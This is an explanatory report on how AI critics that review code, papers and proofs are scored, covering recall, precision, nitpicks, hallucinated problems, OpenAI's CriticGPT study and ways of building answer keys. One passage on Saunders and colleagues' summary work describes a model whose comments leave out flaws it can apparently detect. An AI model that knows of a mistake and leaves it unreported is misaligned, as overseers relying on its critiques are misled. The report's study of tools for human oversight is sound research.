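# How AI critiques are scored for missed flaws, nitpicks and hallucinated problems

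## The ways a critique can be wrong

An AI critic is a language model that reads a piece of work, such as a computer program, a scientific paper, a mathematical proof or an argument in prose, and writes down what is wrong with it. Its whole output on one piece of work is a critique, which consists of comments that each make a single objection. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical critic, built at OpenAI. It takes in a question and a chatbot's answer, quotes passages from the answer and attaches a comment to each. OpenAI built it to help the people who grade such answers, because graders overlook errors.

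Most of the measurements come from code review, in which a second person, or now an AI critic, checks a proposed change to a program before it goes in. Researchers also use critics to review papers. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) notes that these critics already find errors that experts confirm, but also raise many objections that fail. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes using a critic to attack arguments in economic theory.

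Bad objections waste people's time. The curl project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer tool, used to pay outsiders for reports of security holes. It permanently closed the programme after AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5%, according to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026).

### One program, ten comments

Suppose a shop wants a function that takes a list of orders and returns their average price, leaving out refunded orders, and returns 0 for an empty list. A programmer writes this in Python:

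```python
def average_price(orders):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, len(orders)):
        if not orders[i]["refunded"]:
            total += orders[i]["price"]
    return total / len(orders)
```

Given three orders of $10, $20 and $30, with the $20 order refunded, the function should return $20 but returns $10. It has three separate flaws, and a long critique of it might read as follows.

| | Comment | What it is |
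|---|---|---|
| 1 | The loop starts at 1 and skips the first order. | Real flaw: Python numbers list positions from 0 |
| 2 | The last line divides by the number of all orders, refunded ones included. | Real flaw |
| 3 | An empty list causes a division by zero, and the program stops. | Real flaw |
| 4 | `total` would be clearer as `total_price`. | Nitpick |
| 5 | The function has no description at the top. | Nitpick |
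| 6 | The function does not declare the type of its input. | Nitpick |
| 7 | Python's built-in `sum` would make this shorter. | Nitpick |
| 8 | The loop runs past the end of the list and crashes. | Hallucinated problem: the loop stops at the last order |
| 9 | Dividing whole numbers throws away the cents. | Hallucinated problem: in Python 3 this division keeps the fraction |
| 10 | The function fails to convert foreign currencies. | Hallucinated problem: nobody asked for that |

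A nitpick is a criticism that is true but too minor to be worth the reader's time. A hallucinated problem, or false alarm, is a reported flaw that does not exist. Together they make up a critique's noise.

Suppose a second critic writes only comments 1 and 2. Both comments are right, but the critic has missed the crash on an empty list. A missed flaw is harder to notice than a false alarm, because a reader can check a comment on the page but has no prompt to look for a missing one. *Theorist Toolbox* makes the same point about arguments, that a claim may still be wrong even if every attempt a critic made to refute it failed.

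Comments 8 and 10 belong to recognisable types. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models short programs with descriptions of what the programs should do, then sorted 4,190 explanations the models gave for rejecting correct programs. In 48.2% of the explanations, the models claimed a logic error, often without an example that would show it. In another 14.1%, they faulted the code for breaking a requirement that wasn't in the description. Complaints about speed or style were rare. But these models had to justify rejecting the code, which calls for a fault that sounds serious, so a critic that is free to comment on anything may well nitpick more.

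McAleese and colleagues consider two critiques of the same buggy program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim. The other raises two minor quibbles and gets nothing wrong. The first is arguably more useful, but it is the only one with an error, so counting mistakes alone would rank them badly.

### Recall, precision and F1

The usual remedy is to keep two scores. Recall is the share of real flaws that the critic reports:

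recall = flaws caught / (flaws caught + flaws missed)

Computing it takes a list of flaws known in advance, the reference flaws. Precision is the share of the critic's comments that report real flaws:

precision = comments that report real flaws / all comments

F1 folds the two into one number, their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

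For the shop's function, with its three reference flaws, the two critiques score like this:

| | Two comments | Ten comments |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 2/3 = 67% | 3/3 = 100% |
| Precision, nitpicks counted as noise | 2/2 = 100% | 3/10 = 30% |
| F1 on that count | 80% | 46% |
| Precision, nitpicks counted as real | 2/2 = 100% | 7/10 = 70% |
| F1 on that count | 80% | 82% |

The short critique wins easily on one count and loses narrowly on the other, and the only difference between the counts is how they treat four remarks about naming and layout. A precision figure therefore means little without the rule for nitpicks. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,000 real code changes, counts every comment that matches no reference flaw as false. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for constructive suggestions, including stylistic ones, even when they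 are unrelated to the known defect. The same critic could score very differently on these two tests. F1 also gives the same weight to a crash and a wrong average, a problem that severity weights are meant to correct.

Real critics do much worse than either invented one. The best combination of tool and model in *SWR-Bench* reached an F1 of 19.38%. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), which has work reviewed in a separate session from the one that produced it, the average critique contained 4.5 findings. Of these, 1.4 matched a known error and 3.1 did not, and the critique missed another 3.6 errors. The paper reports 31.5% precision, 27.1% recall and an F1 of 28.6%. Dividing the average counts gives slightly different precision and recall (31.1% and 28.0%), partly because of rounding and partly because the paper scores each piece of work separately and then averages the scores.

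Some test items should contain no flaw worth reporting, so that the test can measure how often a critic objects to sound work. Half of the changes in *SWR-Bench* are clean in this sense. Recall is undefined on these items because there is nothing to catch, and every comment is noise. On one set of short Python tasks, Jin and Chen found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rejected 26.2% of correct programs when the prompt asked only for a yes or no. The rate rose to 58.5% when the prompt also asked for an explanation, and to 73.2% when it asked for both an explanation and a repair.

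Precision and recall can also be applied to whole verdicts, but this is a weaker test of a critique. In *CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024), the critic decides whether an answer is wrong, and precision and recall count answers rather than individual flaws. A critic that rejected the shop's function solely because "the loop runs past the end of the list" would get full credit, even though it missed all three real flaws and invented another. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scored models' judgments of 888 machine-written proofs in advanced mathematics in two ways, first by verdict alone and then by also comparing the models' reasons with those of human experts. On flawed proofs, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 73.3 by verdict alone and 55.1 when its reasons also counted.

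### Why length cuts both ways

Suppose each comment a critic writes has a 15% chance of being false, whatever the other comments are like. A comment is then sound with probability 0.85, and two comments are both sound with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. So a two-comment critique contains at least one false comment 28% of the time. For eight comments the chance that all are sound is 0.85 to the eighth power, or 0.27, and at least one is false 73% of the time. In general, for n comments with an error chance of p each:

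chance of at least one false comment = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The critic has become no less careful between two comments and eight. On average 85% of its comments are sound in both cases.

The same formula gives the chance that a critique names a particular flaw. If each comment has, say, a 10% chance of naming it, a critique with n comments has a 1 − 0.9ⁿ chance.

| Comments | At least one false comment | A given flaw caught | Average number of false comments | Share of comments that are false |
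|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 10% | 0.15 | 15% |
| 2 | 28% | 19% | 0.3 | 15% |
| 4 | 48% | 34% | 0.6 | 15% |
| 8 | 73% | 57% | 1.2 | 15% |
| 16 | 93% | 81% | 2.4 | 15% |

A yes/no question about a whole critique, such as "does it contain any false problem?", penalises length, because a longer critique is more likely to contain at least one false problem even if its individual comments are just as reliable. McAleese and colleagues had raters mark, on a seven-point scale, whether a critique included any hallucinated bugs or nitpicks, so longer critiques will tend to look worse on that question too. Measuring the rate of false problems per comment avoids this bias.

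Scoring a critique by the flaws it finds, on the other hand, favors critics that comment more. Pereira and colleagues count a known defect as found if at least one comment identifies it, so extra comments can raise this score but never lower it. They also report the share of comments that are useful. On that measure alone, Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, would look strong, since 78.0% of its comments were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. Both figures are averages across three language models acting as judges, which agreed more on which critics did better than on the exact scores.

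Per-comment error rates also don't show how many false comments a reader meets in each critique. At a 15% error rate, two-comment critiques average about one false comment for every three critiques, while eight-comment critiques average more than one each. A critic judged on that rate alone could also do well by making only one safe remark. It helps to also report the number of false comments per critique, as Zeng and colleagues do.

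Their counts also show where the arithmetic above is too simple. Two of the tools they tested ran on the same model, DeepSeek-R1. PR-Review made 1.66 comments per change, 1.41 of them false by the benchmark's rule, and had a recall of 25.5%. Hybrid-Review, which also feeds the model reports from conventional error-checking software, made 7.95 comments per change, 7.60 of them false, and had a recall of 28.4%. If each comment were an independent chance to catch each flaw, and Hybrid-Review's comments were as good as PR-Review's, Hybrid-Review should have caught roughly three quarters of the flaws. The comparison is rough because the tools differ in more than length, but it fits the expectation that a critic names the easy flaws early and then raises weaker objections or repeats the same flaw.

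False comments are not independent, because one misreading of a program can produce four wrong comments about it. If each comment has a 15% chance of being false and every critique were either entirely right or entirely wrong, only 15% of eight-comment critiques would contain a false comment. If the errors were instead spread as evenly as possible, every eight-comment critique would contain at least one. The 73% figure, which assumes independence, falls between these extremes. The average is 1.2 false comments per critique in all three cases, because it doesn't depend on whether the errors are linked.

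*Refute-or-Promote* reports an extreme case of correlated errors. More than 80 AI agents, including some explicitly told to attack the finding, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security hole. A single practical test showed that the hole did not exist. If each agent's chance of being wrong had been 50%, independent of the others, they would all have been wrong about once in 10²⁴ tries. There is even less reason to treat one model's comments within a single critique as independent.

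### Two opposite uses of "false positive"

Papers on critics use "false positive" in opposite senses, depending on what they count as a positive. If a positive is a reported error, a false positive is an objection to sound work. If a positive is a judgment that the work is correct, a false positive is flawed work that passed. Readers comparing published error rates need to check which sense each paper uses.

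Papers use "false positive" in opposite senses. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) uses it for the pedantic rejection of a valid proof. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) also uses it for the rejection of a valid proof, and reports a false positive rate of up to 37.3% on correct proofs for prompts tuned to find errors. Jin and Chen use it for a buggy program that the model accepted. Kong and colleagues use it in both senses. In their error analysis it means a flawed proof that was accepted, and in the instructions for their automatic grader it means an unfounded objection.

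From here on, this report uses "false alarm" and "missed flaw" instead of the statistical terms, because each has only one meaning. When Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o for a verdict with an explanation, its false positive rate on one set of tasks was 0.00%. A reader who takes "positive" to mean that a flaw was found would conclude that GPT-4o raised no false alarms, but in the same setting it rejected 58.5% of the correct programs.

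## The OpenAI experiment that measured the trade-off

OpenAI first tested critics on summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to criticise short summaries of stories, encyclopedia entries and news articles. They then asked people to find as many flaws as they could, either alone or with eight of the model's comments. People who saw the comments found about 50% more flaws. Some summaries had a known flaw, because the researchers had asked the writer to hide one. People found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with the comments.

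The extra comments were about as reliable as the others. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of comments valid when the reader had help and 73% when the reader had none. But readers with help wrote more comments, so the number of invalid ones also grew. Valid comments rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.2 to about 0.4. Most of the additional flaws people found were minor, but some were more serious. The task was also easy, since a person needs only about ten minutes to evaluate one of these summaries, according to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022).

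Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model's comments convey everything it can tell about a summary. They took two summaries that a model had written of the same text and picked the better one in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of how likely each summary was to contain a flaw, with no explanation. The second used the model's written comments, which people had rated for validity and severity. Choosing by the estimates gave better summaries, so the model had some information that its comments left out. This gap didn't shrink in larger models, but on two simpler tasks, addition and reading-comprehension questions, choosing by the comments worked better. Saunders and colleagues suggest one innocent explanation for the gap: a model may recognise the style of a careless writer without detecting any particular mistake. But if the model detects a mistake and doesn't mention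 it, the reader still gets a critique with a missed flaw.

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues moved from critiques of summaries to critiques of code. They built their critic, CriticGPT, from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Today's critics are far stronger, so CriticGPT's error rates are mainly of historical interest. The study is still useful as a complete example of how to score a critic, because it measured missed bugs and noise separately and then varied the balance between them.

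### Planting the bugs

To count missed bugs, the researchers needed code with known bugs in it. They paid contractors to edit bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each one as if they had just caught it in a review. In one example, ChatGPT had written a function that makes a list of n empty lists. A contractor changed one line:

```python
# ChatGPT's version
def n_lists(n):
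    return [[] for _ in range(n)]

# After the contractor's edit
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

The edited version returns one list repeated n times instead of n separate lists, so adding an item to any of them adds it to all, even though the two versions' results look the same. The contractor's description of this problem served as the reference flaw.

The researchers wanted subtle bugs, so they gave the contractors a critic to test them on. A bug was supposed to qualify only if the critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. This filter mostly removes bugs that the critic almost always catches. If the critic catches a bug with probability q on each attempt, the chance that it misses at least once in three is 1 − q³. A bug that it catches half the time would qualify 88% of the time, and one that it catches 90% of the time would qualify 27% of the time. The researchers didn't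 enforce the filter strictly, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably harder to spot, both for critics and for themselves.

Because planted bugs may differ from the ones a model makes by itself, McAleese and colleagues also tested critics on a second set of natural bugs from ChatGPT's answers. A person had already given each answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem. The natural bugs were less severe on average than the planted ones. They were also easier to find, partly because the set could only include bugs that somebody had already noticed.

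The researchers also checked that the edits left no obvious traces by training separate models, called discriminators, to tell edited code from unedited code. Small discriminators did badly at this. The researchers had hoped the discriminators would also show how many flaws critics detected but didn't report, as in the work on summaries. But the discriminators were evidently a poor guide to what critics could find, because critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time in the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong.

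### Six questions about each critique

Contractors then rated four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing who or what had written them. They also saw a description of the known bug, and answered six questions about each critique on a scale from 1 to 7. On the first five questions, a 4 meant "I'm unsure".

| What the contractor judged | A score of 1 | A score of 7 |
|---|---|---|
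| Whether the critique pointed out the known bug | Definitely missed it | Definitely included it |
| Whether it missed any clear and severe problem | Missed problems | Mentioned all of them |
| Whether it contained at least one nitpick | No | Yes |
| Whether it contained at least one "fake problem", meaning a hallucinated one | No | Yes |
| How concise it was | Very wordy | Very concise |
| How good it was overall, relative to the others | The worst | The best |

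The first two questions measure something like recall, and the next two measure noise. The first question is narrower than the second, because a critique can catch the planted bug and still miss a severe problem that ChatGPT itself introduced. McAleese and colleagues call performance on the second question comprehensiveness.

When gathering training data, the researchers included the contractor's own description of the planted bug as one of the four critiques. Contractors tended to rate their own descriptions higher than independent raters did. In the final evaluation, nobody rated their own critiques.

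The researchers mostly used the scores to compare critiques of the same code, since people rate more consistently within one comparison than across many. If critique A gets a 1 for comprehensiveness and critique B gets a 2, B wins on comprehensiveness. A tie counts as half a win for each. Repeating this over many comparisons gives a preference rate, which the paper often converts into Elo points, the scale that chess players use for their ratings:

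chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons.

The two noise questions are yes/no questions about a whole critique, but contractors answer them on a scale from 1 to 7. The scale measures how sure a contractor is that the critique contains at least one nitpick or fake problem, not how many it contains. A critique with one obvious fake problem and a critique with six should therefore both get a 7.

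The form therefore penalises longer critiques. CriticGPT quoted four passages on average in its usual setting, while people working alone made fewer comments, so some of the difference in their noise scores must come from length.

In one of the paper's sample critiques, CriticGPT reviewed a function that ChatGPT had written to open files only if they are inside a folder called `/safedir`. The code checked whether the file's path began with `/safedir`, so it would also have opened files in a folder called `/safedir2`. The critique identified this security hole. It also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, and for error messages that might reveal sensitive details. McAleese and colleagues concede that it overstated how serious these other issues were. If the security hole were the reference flaw, this critique should get a 7 on the form's first question and a high score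 for nitpicking. A critique that contained only the comment about the security hole should also get a 7, but with a lower score for nitpicking.

### Turning ratings into a critic

The researchers used the ratings to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first trained a reward model, a language model that predicts how highly contractors would rate a critique overall. They then trained CriticGPT to write critiques with higher predicted ratings. Contractors had instructions to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks, so the reward model learned a single score that combined all of these qualities.

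After this training, CriticGPT made fewer false or trivial objections than ChatGPT, but its critiques could be less comprehensive on natural bugs. The researchers suggest this was because the training favoured precision over recall and because ChatGPT had received more training overall. CriticGPT had also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. It did better on both precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT with a more similar amount of training.

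Training a critic on a single score fixes the balance between finding bugs and avoiding noise, and changing that balance would normally mean training the critic again. The researchers wanted to adjust it without retraining.

### Searching for a longer critique

OpenAI's solution was Force Sampling Beam Search, which makes the critic write many critiques of the same code and then picks one. It relies on the format of the critiques, in which the critic quotes a passage of code, called a highlight, and comments on it.

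1. Add the mark that opens a highlight, so that the critic has to quote something. Let it write four different critiques from that point.
2. Score the four with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the signal that ends each of these two critiques, along with any last paragraph that has no highlight. Add the opening mark again, which forces another comment, and let the critic write four continuations of each.
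4. Keep the best two of these eight and repeat, for four rounds in total.
5. Gather the critiques from all the rounds and choose a winner.

The first round produces 4 critiques and the other three produce 8 each, so there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 to choose from. The winner is the one with the highest value of

reward + length modifier × number of highlights

The reward is the reward model's score. The researchers set the length modifier, a number that determines how much credit a critique gets for each highlight. Suppose the best candidates of each length have the invented rewards below.

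| Highlights | Reward | Total, modifier 0 | Total, modifier 0.2 | Total, modifier 0.4 | Total, modifier 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | **1.0** | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | **1.5** | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 | **2.2** | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | **3.1** |

With no credit for length, the two-highlight critique scores highest. As the modifier rises, longer critiques score highest instead. The modifier is in effect the largest drop in reward that the researchers will accept for one more highlight. In this example, going from three highlights to four lowers the reward by 0.3, so the four-highlight critique beats the three-highlight one only when the modifier is above 0.3.

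The modifier affects only the final choice, because the earlier rounds keep the critiques with the highest reward whatever their length. The researchers could therefore change the number of highlights in CriticGPT's critiques without retraining it. They tried four values of the modifier, which gave averages of about two, three, four and five highlights. In the paper, results for CriticGPT use the four-highlight setting unless otherwise stated.

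Every highlight gets the same length credit, whether its comment describes a crash or complains about a variable name. Forcing another comment can also create noise, since the critic has to quote something even when it has no real problems left to report. The method therefore depends on the reward model scoring padded critiques low enough that the extra credit doesn't make up for it.

### The trade-off curve

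Each setting of the modifier gives a different operating point, or balance between finding flaws and avoiding noise. McAleese and colleagues plotted these points for the natural bugs, with comprehensiveness on one axis and avoidance of hallucinated problems and nitpicks on the other. As CriticGPT wrote more highlights, its critiques became more comprehensive but also noisier. The line through the points is a frontier showing the least noise the critic can produce at each level of comprehensiveness.

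Some of that slope would appear even if the comments never got worse. With a constant 15% error rate per comment, going from two comments to five would raise the chance of at least one fake problem from 28% to 56%. A steeper rise would suggest that the later comments are less reliable, but the curve can't separate the effect of more comments from the effect of worse ones, because both axes are based on ratings of whole critiques. Counting the good and bad comments at each setting would have separated the two.

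Using the same search and reward model with ChatGPT made its critiques more comprehensive, but they were always noisier than CriticGPT's. They were also longer, averaging between four and seven highlights across the same range of settings, so this comparison has the same problem with length.

### Which critiques people preferred

For natural bugs, the paper gives three overall preference rates. A rate of 50% would mean that contractors had no preference.

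| Comparison | Share of comparisons won by the first | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person working alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| A person with CriticGPT's help against a person working alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

Most papers report 95% intervals, which would be nearly twice as wide as these. Even with 95% intervals, all three rates would be clearly above 50%. The 2.4-point difference between the first two rates is too small to tell whether a person with CriticGPT's help wrote better critiques than CriticGPT alone.

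OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". That figure is the preference rate in the second row, meaning that another contractor preferred the assisted critique in about 60% of comparisons. It doesn't measure how many more bugs people caught.

On planted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones more than 80% of the time. Both CriticGPT and ChatGPT caught many more of these bugs than the contractors did. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to match CriticGPT's catch rate without the search.

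Results on the planted bugs may overstate how well CriticGPT performs, because most of its training data came from the same process. But the contractors tested many of these bugs on earlier critics and tried to keep those the critics sometimes missed, which should have made the set harder for a machine. The 62.8% on natural bugs is the better guide to how CriticGPT would compare with people on ordinary ChatGPT answers.

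The human reviewers in these comparisons reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on a typical critique and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' lower catch rate mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs. So the models' main advantage was that they made more comments, which is also a reason to expect more nitpicks and hallucinated problems from them.

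### What people added

Critiques by people working alone contained hallucinated problems and nitpicks much less often than CriticGPT's, and CriticGPT's contained them less often than ChatGPT's. The rates for people working with CriticGPT fell between those for people alone and CriticGPT alone.

These assisted reviewers started with CriticGPT's critique already filled in and could edit it freely. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often rewrote comments or added their own. Their critiques were much more comprehensive than those of people working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's.

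On the trade-off plot, the assisted reviewers landed beyond CriticGPT's frontier. Their critiques had less noise than similarly comprehensive critiques from CriticGPT at any setting the researchers tried. The reviewers must have been better at picking out bad comments than the search and its reward model were, because shortening the critiques by deleting comments at random would have removed real bugs along with the noise and made the critiques less comprehensive.

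This is the study's best evidence that having people check a critic's comments can improve the trade-off between missed flaws and nitpicks or hallucinated problems, whereas changing the number of comments only reduces one at the expense of the other. It doesn't show that the checking is worth a skilled reviewer's time. There was also no clear benefit from checking in contractors' overall preferences, since they favored assisted reviewers and CriticGPT alone over unassisted people by similar margins.

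### Raters agreed more about bugs than about noise

The study's raters agreed much more about whether a critique had caught the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or contained a hallucinated problem, so the bug-catching scores are more reliable. McAleese and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance.

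The first question is easier because the rater has a description of the bug and only has to look for it in the critique. To judge comprehensiveness, the rater has to think of problems that the critique doesn't mention. To judge a nitpick, the rater has to decide how much a true remark matters. Deciding whether a problem is fake can mean working out what the code does, which is hard if the objection is obscure.

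The trade-off curve plots comprehensiveness against noise, so both of its axes depend on the questions that raters found harder. Averaging over many ratings reduces the effect of random disagreement, but it doesn't correct a bias that raters share. For example, most of them might accept a confident but false claim about an unfamiliar library.

When two contractors compared the same pair of critiques, they often disagreed about which was better overall. They agreed considerably more when the code contained a planted bug and they had its description. Critics trained only on ratings of critiques of code without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests, on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that inconsistent ratings produced a worse reward model.

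### Answers that had already passed

The researchers also ran CriticGPT, without the search, on a large sample of mostly non-code ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

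The 6% covers "flawless" answers generally, while the 24% covers only those in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. The paper doesn't say how often CriticGPT did so, but suppose it reported problems in half of 1,000 "flawless" answers. Contractors would then have confirmed a serious problem in 24% of those 500, or 120 answers. That is 12% of the total, which would make the gain a factor of two instead of four.

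In the other 76% of cases where CriticGPT reported a problem, the contractor didn't think the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Some of those objections were presumably correct but minor, and others were wrong. The 24% may also include mistakes, since OpenAI acknowledges that contractors sometimes give wrong ratings after reading a hallucinated problem.

The reward model also helped the researchers decide which answers to check first. When they prioritized answers whose critiques had high predicted ratings, they were more likely to catch a real problem and saw fewer hallucinated ones. When time is limited, this works better than checking in random order.

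### Competition code

One experiment measured whether critiques helped people reach the right decision. The researchers collected solutions to difficult programming-competition problems and ran tests to find out which worked. Contractors saw a working solution and a failing one and had 20 minutes to say which was which, without running the code. Some also saw a critique of each solution.

The critiques made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect the contest was uneven. ChatGPT needed many attempts at problems this hard to produce a convincing pair of solutions, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique and couldn't spot the bugs that remained. The critic was also an early version that didn't use the search, so the finished CriticGPT might have done better.

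The result still matters for interpreting the others, because in this experiment people's judgments of the code could be checked against an independent answer. In the other experiments, contractors rated the critiques, and a critique can earn a high rating without changing anyone's decision. The format was also a hard test for a critic that reports false bugs. One of the two solutions always worked, so any bug reported in it was false. A contractor who saw objections to both solutions would have had to work out which were real, which may be as hard as judging the code without help.

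### The balance they could not choose

The study also used only short pieces of code, with no multi-file projects. OpenAI planned to use critics like CriticGPT in its own rating work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes CriticGPT as unsuitable for deployment, though it influenced the code reviewer that OpenAI built later.

McAleese and colleagues found a way to set the balance between missed bugs and noise, but said they didn't know which setting was best. They aimed to improve ChatGPT's training, in which a contractor may reward bad code if the critic misses a bug, or penalise good code if it invents one. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data, but warned that critics might also introduce consistent biases of their own, which could make the training worse.

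To find the best setting, the OpenAI researchers would have had to collect a separate set of ratings with the critic at each point on the curve, train a model on each set and compare the code the models wrote. They judged this too expensive.

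## Preparing known flaws and matching comments to them

To count the flaws a critic misses, a tester needs an answer key, which lists the known flaws in each piece of work. McAleese and colleagues made theirs by paying contractors to insert bugs. A tester can also have a model insert flaws, identify existing ones from later bug fixes, or take them from human reviewers' comments.

| Source of the flaws | Realism | Difficulty | Completeness |
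|---|---|---|---|
| People insert them | May differ from natural mistakes | Adjustable, by trying each flaw on a critic first | Lists the inserted flaw, but not others already in the work |
| A model inserts them | May be artificial, or too slight to matter | Varies with the kind of flaw | Same gap as above |
| Past bug fixes | Real flaws that caused trouble | Often hard, because reviewers let them through | Lists only bugs that somebody later fixed |
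| Human review comments | Real concerns, including matters of taste | Varies, and some need knowledge of the project | Lists only what those reviewers raised |

None of these keys is complete, so a critic can make a correct comment that isn't in the key. This matters little for recall but a lot for precision.

### Tracing flaws from later fixes

Software projects keep a history of which change last touched each line of code. A method called SZZ uses this history to trace the lines that a bug fix altered back to the earlier change that introduced them. Suppose a programmer corrected the shop function's `range(1, len(orders))` in March, and the history shows that the line was added in January. The January change then gets a reference flaw.

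The method can attribute a bug to the wrong change, for example when a fix also tidies up unrelated lines. It also can't find a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

Another problem is that the answers are public. A model may have seen the fix during training, and a critic that can search the web or read the project's later history could look it up. Keys made from public review comments have the same weakness. Yang, He and Zhou (2026) used such comments to test three AI coding tools in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, so they turned off web access and removed the later history from each project.

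### Flaws written by a model

Using a model makes it easy to insert hundreds of flaws. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) did this with scientific papers to test which errors their AI review system could catch. The system had reviewed every paper in the main track of AAAI-26, a large AI conference.

They took 120 papers from the previous year's conference and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 edit the source text, introducing one error at a time. This produced 783 altered papers. The errors were of five kinds, whose initials give the test its name, SPECS:

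- Story: the problem the paper addresses, and whether the evidence supports its main claim.
- Presentation: clarity and organisation.
- Evaluations: the experiments, such as a missing comparison or a misread result.
- Correctness: equations, proofs and algorithms.
- Significance: how the work relates to earlier research.

Biswas and colleagues then had each altered paper reviewed both by a model given a single prompt and by the full system. That system looked for the five kinds of error in five separate stages, combined its findings into a draft, criticised the draft and revised it. A model acting as judge gave credit only if the review explicitly identified the inserted error, and the judge had to quote the passage that did so.

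| Kind of error | Altered papers | Caught with a single prompt | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The full system caught more errors of every kind, but its finished reviews left out some that it had found earlier. The stage that looked for problems of significance caught 53% of them by itself, but the finished reviews mentioned only 45%.

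These figures measure only recall. The test has no clean papers, and nobody scored the rest of each review, so extra objections don't lower the score. Five separate searches probably produce more objections than one prompt, and some of the extra ones may be noise. In a separate survey, the conference's participants rated the AI reviews as more likely than human ones to overemphasise minor issues.

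The answer key is also uncertain. Automatic checks confirmed that the passage to be edited existed and that the paper still compiled after GPT-5.4's edit, but not that the edit created a flaw worth reporting. Two people inspected a sample of 35 edits. They agreed that 22 were valid errors a reviewer should raise and that 9 were too minor to mention, and they disagreed about the other 4. They agreed on only 3 valid errors among the 7 presentation edits and 3 among the 7 significance edits.

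On that sample, a critic that reported every error except the 9 minor ones would have scored 26 out of 35, or 74%. Some of the system's apparent misses may therefore have been errors it was right to leave out. The sample is too small to correct the overall figures, but it suggests that the correctness results, where the inspectors accepted 6 of 7 edits, are more trustworthy than the presentation results.

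*Sphinx* (2026), a test of code review, takes its reference flaws from mistakes a model makes while trying to solve a programming problem. To find them, a model is prompted to compare that code with the version the project accepted. The flaws should resemble the mistakes models make in practice, but two programs can differ and both be right, so the reference flaws depend on a model's judgment of which differences matter. If the two versions do the same thing and are similar in quality, the model is told to answer "No comment", and the item becomes a clean case.

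### Comments from human reviewers

Human review comments have the advantage that somebody thought each one worth writing, and most are true. Yang and colleagues checked 1,987 substantive comments on instruction files, which tell AI coding tools how to behave in a project, and rejected only 25 as false. For each comment, they looked at whether the author had later changed the text, how the author had replied, and whether the claim agreed with the code and its documentation.

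To turn discussions into lists of flaws, Zeng and colleagues had a model read the discussion of each code change and list the corrections that reviewers had asked for. They ran the model three times and kept a change only if all three lists agreed. Graduate students then checked a sample, with two reading each change, and removed changes where reviewers had asked only for formatting or documentation. These filters make the answer key cleaner but leave out many of the ambiguous and trivial cases that a critic would meet in practice.

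A tester also has to check that people wrote the human comments, because otherwise a critic could score well by agreeing with another AI. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) is a test built from 350 code changes, and it excludes any where AI tools had apparently written more than 30% of the review comments.

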